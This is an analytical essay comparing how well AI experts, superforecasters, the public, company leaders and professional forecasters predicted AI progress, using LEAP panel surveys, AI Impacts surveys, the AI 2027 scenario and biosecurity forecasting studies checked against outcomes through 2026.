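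Members of the public were far more sensitive to wording. When the institute asked them for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be larger than the eightfold gap between the groups. Both groups saw the same wording, so its effect casts more doubt on the size of each estimate than on whether the experts were more worried.

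*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that its authors reposted in 2026, argues that these probabilities do not come from any validated method and that policymakers should not treat them as if they did. The XPT attempted that kind of validation, but its first results do not provide it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites newer expert estimates of 0.3% for a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and 2% for one by 2050. The 2030 figure is 30 times the 0.01% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for a catastrophe by the same date, although the two studies may have defined catastrophe differently.

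## The panel forecasts of 2025 and 2026: has the gap closed?

In 2022, AI experts gave clearly higher forecasts of AI progress than superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute put new questions to both groups in 2025 through LEAP, its repeated survey, most of that difference had disappeared. By spring 2026, superforecasters in the survey expected faster progress than experts on several questions.

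### How LEAP works

LEAP's panellists answer five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. In the first three waves of questions, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

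Each question comes with background information and, where possible, past values of the quantity being forecast. A superforecaster who has never heard of a benchmark can therefore see its recent scores before making a forecast.

The experts who answered weren't quite typical of those the institute invited. About 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of the people invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the medians barely changed. But their statistical tests of differences between groups used the uncorrected answers.

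### A small difference at launch

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts, drawn from 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. The superforecasters did not differ significantly from the experts on 47 of them (69%), predicted less progress on 18 (26%) and predicted more on 3 (4%). Chance alone would produce three or four significant differences in 68 tests, so finding 21 suggests that the experts did tend to predict faster progress.

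But there are fewer than 68 separate comparisons, because the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the same question and date count as three forecasts. One question about self-driving cars accounted for six of the 18 cases in which superforecasters predicted less progress. All three cases in which they predicted more came from one question about drugs in 2040.

The average difference was small. In a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert would forecast faster progress about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

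The groups disagreed much more about self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. For 2030, the median forecast was 20% among experts, 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters. One expert pointed out that Waymo, the largest operator, was more than doubling in size every year. If the whole sector doubled once a year for six years, its share would reach 17%, close to the experts' median. The superforecasters' median implies a doubling about every 15 months. Panellists with low forecasts argued that the technology must be adjusted to each new city, sometimes down to single intersections, so its success in Phoenix is weak evidence that it will succeed in Boston.

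For drugs, however, superforecasters gave the higher forecast. They expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

The public sample suggests that forecasting skill itself makes people neither more cautious nor more optimistic about AI. The institute had earlier scored 832 of these people on 24 short-term questions, such as the closing price of Meta's shares on a given day. The more accurate half predicted less AI progress than the other half in 28% of comparisons and more in 22%, with no clear difference in the rest.

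### The scenario question and its correction

One question in the first wave led to a reporting error. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the real world. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

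A predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first expert sees no chance that most panellists will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

The original wording also left out the idea of a best match. Panellists would vote for "rapid" if the world were closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one, even if much of what the rapid scenario described hadn't happened.

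After readers pointed out these problems, the institute corrected its summary and report in November 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the first version still circulate, so readers may still see the figure described as a "23% chance".

The error hardly affects the comparison between experts and superforecasters, because the scenario question is only one of the 14. The question asked how a panel of experts would vote, which may help explain why the public gave the rapid scenario a higher figure than experts did, 26%, despite expecting less progress on most questions. A member of the public could give a high answer without personally expecting rapid progress.

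### Forecasts and outcomes so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has not published accuracy scores for LEAP's groups. Its published group scores come from the 2022 tournament. Murphy and colleagues say they will score the panel as questions resolve, but for now the only way to compare the groups' accuracy is to check their published medians against what happened.

The most complete figures are for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In summer 2025, panellists forecast the best score at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 31%, 55% and 75%, and the public's were 27%, 38% and 50%. Murphy and colleagues describe the superforecasters' forecasts as similar to the experts'. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%.

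That result was just inside the experts' middle range of 23.3% to 41.3%, and above the public's range of 20% to 35%. The experts' median forecast missed by 9.7 points and the public's by 13.7, which is 41% more. The gap is wider under the institute's scoring rule for percentiles, which gives the experts' three figures a penalty of 9.35 and the public's 16.3, which is 74% more. It is wider because the public's 75th percentile was too low, and the rule penalises that heavily.

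By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%, according to Todd. The median expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, four years later.

But the benchmark changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Panellists had been forecasting scores on the old version, where a system could lose marks it deserved because a problem was faulty. In the worst case, in which no system could score on any faulty problem, a score of 40.7% on the full set would have meant 70% on the sound problems. The real effect was probably smaller, but some of the rise to 94% may come from better problems instead of better systems. In any case, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts, so FrontierMath provides little evidence about which group forecasts better.

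The panel's experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In the wave of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 within weeks of the survey closing.

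A reader's comment under that report points out that the test set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI had solved. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15, so a few lucky answers could make it look good or bad. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems. The experts' median was too low on either figure. Todd's own forecast of 23% was also too low, although he describes it as well above average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

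On the length of tasks AI can complete, superforecasters were very slightly ahead of experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest software task that AI can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians were only about 20 minutes above the new result, with over seven months of the year left.

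In the first wave, one expert wrote that METR's results implied a 4- to 10-fold increase every year. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would grow to between 4 and 7.5 hours by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of six hours was within that range, while the median expert and median superforecaster forecasts were both below it.

Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. He doesn't give an expert median, so we can't compare the two groups on revenue.

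The panel also underestimated a fifth result, mostly because it was given a starting figure that was too low. Todd says that most panellists expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. LEAP had told panellists that the share in autumn 2024 was 2%, but a later version of the same study put it at about 4.1%. Panellists therefore overestimated growth, since they expected the share to double and it grew by about 40%.

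### Does Todd's ranking hold up?

The LEAP medians support only part of Todd's October 2026 ranking, which put experts ahead of superforecasters and the public. Experts clearly beat the public on FrontierMath, but experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were similar there. Superforecasters' median was six minutes higher than experts' on METR's measure, and the revenue figure covers only superforecasters. In LEAP's early waves, experts generally expected somewhat more progress. Because progress was fast, this favours Todd's order, but the difference is too small to show that experts forecast much better.

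Todd also compared each group's median with the result but did not score the ranges around the medians. He reports ranges only for his own forecasts. Three of those ranges contained the result or seemed likely to, and two were much too low. A group with a low median and a wide range can score better than one with a slightly higher median and a narrow range, and wide ranges were the superforecasters' strength in the 2022 tournament.

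He joined the LEAP panel himself in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AI matching human abilities by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. The conclusion that nearly everyone else underestimated the pace of progress therefore partly vindicates him. To his credit, he calls his LEAP forecasts "rushed" and lists several of his own errors.

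One of those errors may be smaller than Todd thinks. He says he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but LEAP asked only for scores by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his 32% was for 1 January 2026, he missed by about nine points, not more than 60. That would also fit his remark that he was more bullish than most, because the experts' median for that date was 31%. Predicting 32% for a year later would have made him more cautious than the typical expert.

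The timing of Todd's review also makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as early as April, if the record passes it, but can't be proved too high until the year is over. Someone checking in October will therefore find many of the underestimates and hardly any of the overestimates. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may yet prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect yet on economic growth or employment.

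Some of the misses, such as the 94% on FrontierMath, are too big for timing to explain. All three groups gave similar, low odds of AI helping to solve a Millennium Problem. Todd's broader claim that almost everyone underestimated what AI could do is well supported for mathematics and programming, but there is much less evidence for his ranking of experts above superforecasters.

### Superforecasters after spring 2026

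The 2026 waves make the pattern even less clear, because superforecasters now expected more than experts on several questions. The table shows group medians from LEAP's reports.

| Question | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of American ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Sales share of AI-discovered drugs among recently approved drugs, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
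| Capacity of very large data centres, 2030 | Late 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks at 80% success | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Spring 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

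Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defined as a commercial AI system that can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. If a majority of the panel ever agrees that such a system exists, the median superforecaster expects that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Both groups put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%.

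With at most 60 superforecasters on the panel, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The harm question, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is also a poor measure of expected progress, since someone who distrusts the safeguards on today's systems could give a high answer however much progress they expect. In the same wave, both groups gave a 50% chance that the American government, the British government or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

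Most of these questions were asked only once, so the answers can't show whether superforecasters had changed their minds. The clearest evidence of a change comes from a question in the first wave that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated nine months later. The question was how important AI will have become by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

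Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose by 0.07. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' 2026 average was almost the same as the experts' 2025 average.

Individual forecasts moved in both directions more than the averages show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. The answers people thought most likely changed more noticeably than the averages. In 2025 superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", and by spring 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century".

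### Catching up, updating better or overshooting?

On the importance scale, superforecasters were catching up. They started lower, moved further and were still below the experts.

The superforecasters' larger revision doesn't mean that they update better. Forecasters who already make full use of what they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a large rise suggests that the news surprised them or that their earlier forecast was too low. The two groups may also have responded equally strongly to the same evidence. The experts rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters by 0.39, as they would have if everyone had moved 53% of the way towards 8.24 on the scale. This doesn't prove the explanation, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can always fit two results, but it does mean that the figures give no reason to think superforecasters learned faster.

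The superforecasters may also have learned from the experts. The institute reports each wave's results, so panellists can see what others think. In September 2025 it published the 2022 tournament's AI results, and a superforecaster who read them would have good reason to raise their forecasts. If they did learn from the experts, agreement between the groups is weaker evidence that both are right.

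On 8-hour software tasks, the superforecasters moved past the experts, forecasting 2028 against the experts' 2030, so catching up can't be the whole explanation. Whether they overshot depends on when AI can do such tasks, but so far their date looks better. At the fourfold annual growth that one expert had taken as the low end of METR's trend, the record would rise from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026 to 8 hours around the start of 2027. Both forecasts would then be too late, the superforecasters' by less.

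The experts' answers also imply a sudden slowdown. Their median for the end of 2026 implies that task length would double about every seven months until then, but their median of 2030 for reaching 8 hours implies a doubling only every 29 to 39 months after that. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months. It is hard to see what in METR's results would justify a slowdown as abrupt as the experts', though medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, since different people can be in the middle each time. Nearly all the panellists answered before METR published the Mythos figure, and we don't know how many experts would still have said 2030 a week later.

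### Why the gap may have narrowed

If faster progress gives experts a growing advantage, the gap between the two groups should have widened after 2022. Todd describes a faster trend in AI capabilities since 2024, yet the groups' forecasts moved closer together over the same period. Where their forecasts are nearly the same, neither group can be much more accurate than the other. This is some evidence against the speed hypothesis, although other things changed too.

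LEAP's background notes are one possible explanation, because they give superforecasters some of the news they may have lacked in 2022. AI was also in the news far more by 2025, so generalists would have heard about major results without looking for them. Both explanations are consistent with earlier access to news having helped experts in 2022, and suggest that this advantage is easy to remove.

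The gap may also look different because LEAP chose different kinds of experts. Its panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as technical researchers, and a smaller share of its experts have ties to effective altruism than in the XPT. Such a panel might expect less progress than the AI experts of 2022 did, even if nobody had changed their mind. Only tracking the same people over several years could show whether superforecasters' views have really changed, and LEAP's repeated questions have so far covered nine months.

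The usual roles were reversed on one question in February 2026, which asked panellists when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters were the most bullish group, with a median of 2028. They had inside knowledge of this subject, and many of them explained that the test's design favoured machines, partly because AI systems could make repeated attempts. Good Judgment has an interest in that explanation, but the superforecasters' early date has held up well, since AI had almost drawn level with them by October.

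## Which experts? Researchers, company leaders and AI forecasting specialists

The people called "AI experts" include the economists and policy specialists on LEAP's panel, researchers who publish machine-learning papers, biologists who study AI's uses in their own field, heads of AI companies and people who forecast AI full time. These groups know different things, and their forecasts have differed greatly in accuracy.

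### Authors of machine-learning papers

AI Impacts, the group behind Katja Grace's surveys, has asked researchers four times when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the years by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
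|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, the date for machines doing every occupation was 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task. It should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey asked only when such machines "could be built". According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts itself doesn't know why the gap is so large.

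Smaller changes of wording matter too. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a probability reaches 50% and others for the probability by a given year. The review estimates that such differences can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The published dates also depend on judgement calls about how to fit and combine curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

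The surveys are still done with care. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group writes to every author it can find from six leading conferences and journals, keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk, and pays respondents about $50. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

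AI Impacts cites that last result as evidence that worried researchers didn't skew the survey, and it is good evidence of that. It also suggests that many of the answers draw little on expertise in machine learning, since people who had barely considered a question answered it much as everyone else did. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts acknowledges that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

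The surveys' shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. Alexander checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey for Asterisk in 2023, and found that the researchers had predicted six too early and six too late. Grace repeated the questions in 2022, and nine milestones came earlier than the new forecasts while none came later. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, a poker program beat a World Series champion in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that to take until 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT achieved five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

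Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, regardless of the date. Someone who always says "six years" looks accurate if the event comes seven years later, but badly wrong if it comes next month. He found that the typical milestone date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. Such a habit would explain how the 2016 researchers did so well without much foresight. Many of them worked on computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about when a program would write a good essay.

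Choosing experts by their publications also leaves out some of the best-informed people. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to survey.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Researchers' largest known error was about mathematics. The December 2024 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

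It took less than two years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

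LEAP's experts came only a little closer. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures reaches 50% in 2037 or 2038, about 16 years before the researchers' median.

The two questions weren't the same. LEAP's question counts substantial help from AI, which is a lower bar than solving a problem outright, and its panel answered several months later, when AI was visibly better at mathematics. Credit disputes also matter less under LEAP's wording. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had developed over months. OpenAI denied this, but even if he were right, AI would have helped substantially. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*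 (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis among problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

The two groups also differed less about the next few years than their medians suggest. If the researchers thought a solution had the same chance of arriving in each year the problem remained unsolved, a 50% chance over 30 years implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(3/30), or about 7%, over the first three. LEAP's experts said 10% for roughly the same date. The log scores would then be −2.7 for the researchers and −2.3 for LEAP's experts, a small difference for medians 16 years apart.

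LEAP's three groups gave similar odds, so the question doesn't favour any of them, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. So some experts were much less surprised than others, but a pooled forecast doesn't show which ones.

Researchers had made a similar mistake before. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. By 2022 they had brought their estimate forward to 2037, which was still about 11 years too late.

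### Experts in the subject AI is applied to

Computer scientists made those errors when asked about mathematics, but knowing the subject doesn't seem to have been enough to forecast well, since djbinder describes most mathematicians as shocked by what happened in 2026. Virology is a better test because the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for forecasts before the results were known.

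The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that risk. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to identify what has gone wrong in an experiment. According to Wish Pittsburgh, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

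By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team on a virology test. The median participant had expected this only after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected such capabilities around 2030 or later. Knowing virology therefore gave the experts no obvious advantage. They could judge how hard the questions were, but they also needed to know how quickly AI was improving at answering them.

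The same experts' median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. They had thought this was at least five years away, but it happened within months, so by their own estimates the risk had already risen fivefold. In a different scenario, where AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, they thought that safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

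Another study found errors in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned some of them internet access alone and the rest internet access plus AI models. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with it (5.2%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare those results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

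| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest. Of the 15 most accurate people on the study's questions, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. But the groups were small, so the comparison is noisy. The p-value was 0.065 for the difference between virologists and everyone else on the AI condition, and 0.239 for the difference between superforecasters and all the experts. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

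Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the true rate, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is to learn. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The virologists were therefore less wrong about the proportional effect of AI, although differences between medians are a rough guide to what individuals expected.

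This trial is therefore good evidence in favour of superforecasters on practical questions about AI's effects, but it provides little evidence about who better forecasts the systems' abilities. People who expected AI to pass a written virology test later than it did also overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. Someone who expected more of AI on every question would have forecast the test better and the trial worse.

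### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models and know how much computing power the next model will get. They can also make some of their own predictions come true by assigning staff and money to them. This influence helps them forecast their products but not, say, legislation.

Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was generally too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the breakthroughs in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

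AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, reports a less flattering record in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and judged one correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that AI agents would join the workforce (Sam Altman of OpenAI) and that AI would be smarter than any human (Elon Musk), all by or during 2025.

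The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. If a leader says in January that something will happen by July, and it happens the following January, the website records a failure and Todd sees a small delay. Todd's approach is more useful to a policymaker, because predicting a major change six months too early is a much smaller mistake than missing it by decades. But a claim can be so vague, or come true so late, that calling it "slightly early" is too generous.

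Selection affects both records. The website features the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme and so the most often wrong. A company's supporters can quote Schmidt on mathematics and leave out Musk on superhuman intelligence. Leaders mostly speak in interviews and essays, usually without probabilities, so no one can calculate their Brier scores or know which forecasts they kept to themselves. LEAP avoids this problem by asking all its panellists the same questions at the same time.

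Leaders also gain from optimism, since it attracts investors, customers and staff. They have real inside knowledge, but outsiders often can't check it. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI's help with research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could have helped competitors. One sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much". METR also depends on the company's cooperation for access, so its report is only a partly independent check on what insiders say.

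In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people in the industry were clearly right that AI would improve very fast, but he is puzzled that the upheaval they predicted in growth and jobs hasn't appeared. Inside knowledge would produce this pattern, because a company can measure its next model but not the economy's response to it, but enthusiasm alone would produce it too.

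Todd's rule therefore needs care when applied to forecasts of more distant events. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising LEAP, says that industry leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If it took three times as long as they forecast, the most the rule allows, the latest date would be about 2037. That is still 13 years before 2050, the date LEAP's median expert later gave for artificial general intelligence as LEAP defines it. However, the definitions differ, and nobody knows whether a rule drawn from six-month forecasts holds over four years.

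### People who forecast AI for a living

The AI Futures Project, a research group directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It described month by month how AI might develop, up to systems far beyond human ability in 2027, and included many figures that people could later check.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on those figures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 12 months would take a little over 18. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the time to 16 months. The estimate depends a good deal on the method of averaging. The February figure groups similar predictions together, while treating each one separately gave a median of 84%, which they considered a worse indicator.

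These are good results for such detailed and unusual predictions, even allowing for the forecasters having graded themselves. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It was too cautious about revenue, giving its largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario also described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which isn't the same as a median. If progress could take a little less time than expected or much more, the most likely date comes before the median date. The authors could then expect reality to run somewhat behind the scenario more often than ahead of it, so a pace of 75% isn't clear evidence that they were too optimistic.

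Their later revisions show how much even specialists depend on information from inside the companies. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member of the team who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. METR then published its report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

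A shift that large within three months is reasonable if the news was as important as they think. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it only tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Mother Jones describes the people who work on such extreme risks as a small world. If many of them shorten their forecasts after reading the same partly redacted report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

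At least the team's dates have moved in both directions. The February grading pointed to a rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the November update moved it earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier each time, as one would expect if respondents kept learning that they had underestimated the pace of progress. But three moves in the same direction could easily be luck, and most of the respondents changed between surveys.

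### Experts who are also practised forecasters

Some of the best AI forecasters are hard to class as either experts or superforecasters. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, became known through forecasting competitions. Steinhardt is another example, and a few of the AI Digest respondents may be too. A superforecaster who has followed AI closely for years may know more about current systems than a published researcher in computer vision.

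How a study classifies people with both AI expertise and forecasting practice can change which group appears more accurate, even when the forecasts are the same. Suppose ten experts with no forecasting practice miss by 20 points on average, ten superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI miss by 18, and five people with both miss by 10. If the five count as experts, the experts' average error is 16.7, which beats the superforecasters' 18. If they count as superforecasters, that group's average error is 15.3, which beats the experts' 20.

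The example also shows why expertise alone may not explain a win for "experts". Knowledge of AI may help most when combined with practice at forecasting, and vice versa. A researcher who knows that a new model is coming still has to decide how far to widen the forecast range, and a calibrated generalist who hasn't heard of the model will centre the range in the wrong place.

Up-to-date knowledge of the most advanced systems seems to have helped forecasters most, judging by the company leaders and the scenario's authors. Publishing conference papers and knowing virology seem to have helped much less. The samples are too small and self-selected to support a firmer conclusion. AI Impacts analysed answers from about 8% of the researchers it invited, only 17 virologists forecast the laboratory trial, and the November update has six authors. The only company leaders with a track record are the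 few whose remarks people noticed and repeated. Both they and the scenario's authors also chose careers that make most sense for people who expect AI to advance quickly.

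## Do experts know more, or do they expect more change? Evidence from other fields

AI experts may have come closer to the actual outcomes than superforecasters in 2022 simply because they expected more change. Someone who always expects fast change will forecast well whenever change is fast, whether or not they understand the field. We therefore can't tell from scores during the AI boom whether experts knew more or just expected more change. Fields where little changed are a better test, as are questions on which knowledge would lead to a lower forecast.

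### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

XPT participants also answered questions about two climate technologies, green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so they were forecasting about two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians and results for 2024.

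| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts and superforecasters both expected far too much progress on hydrogen and direct air capture, and the experts were further off on each. On hydrogen, the experts missed by $4 and the superforecasters by $3. On direct air capture, the experts' median was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

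The two-year horizon should have helped the experts on carbon capture. Large plants take years to plan and build, so people in the industry could have known in 2022 roughly which ones might be running in 2024. But that knowledge may have misled them. Insiders hear about many planned projects, and developers are keener to announce plants than delays. A generalist who knew less about the plans might have made a forecast closer to the existing total.

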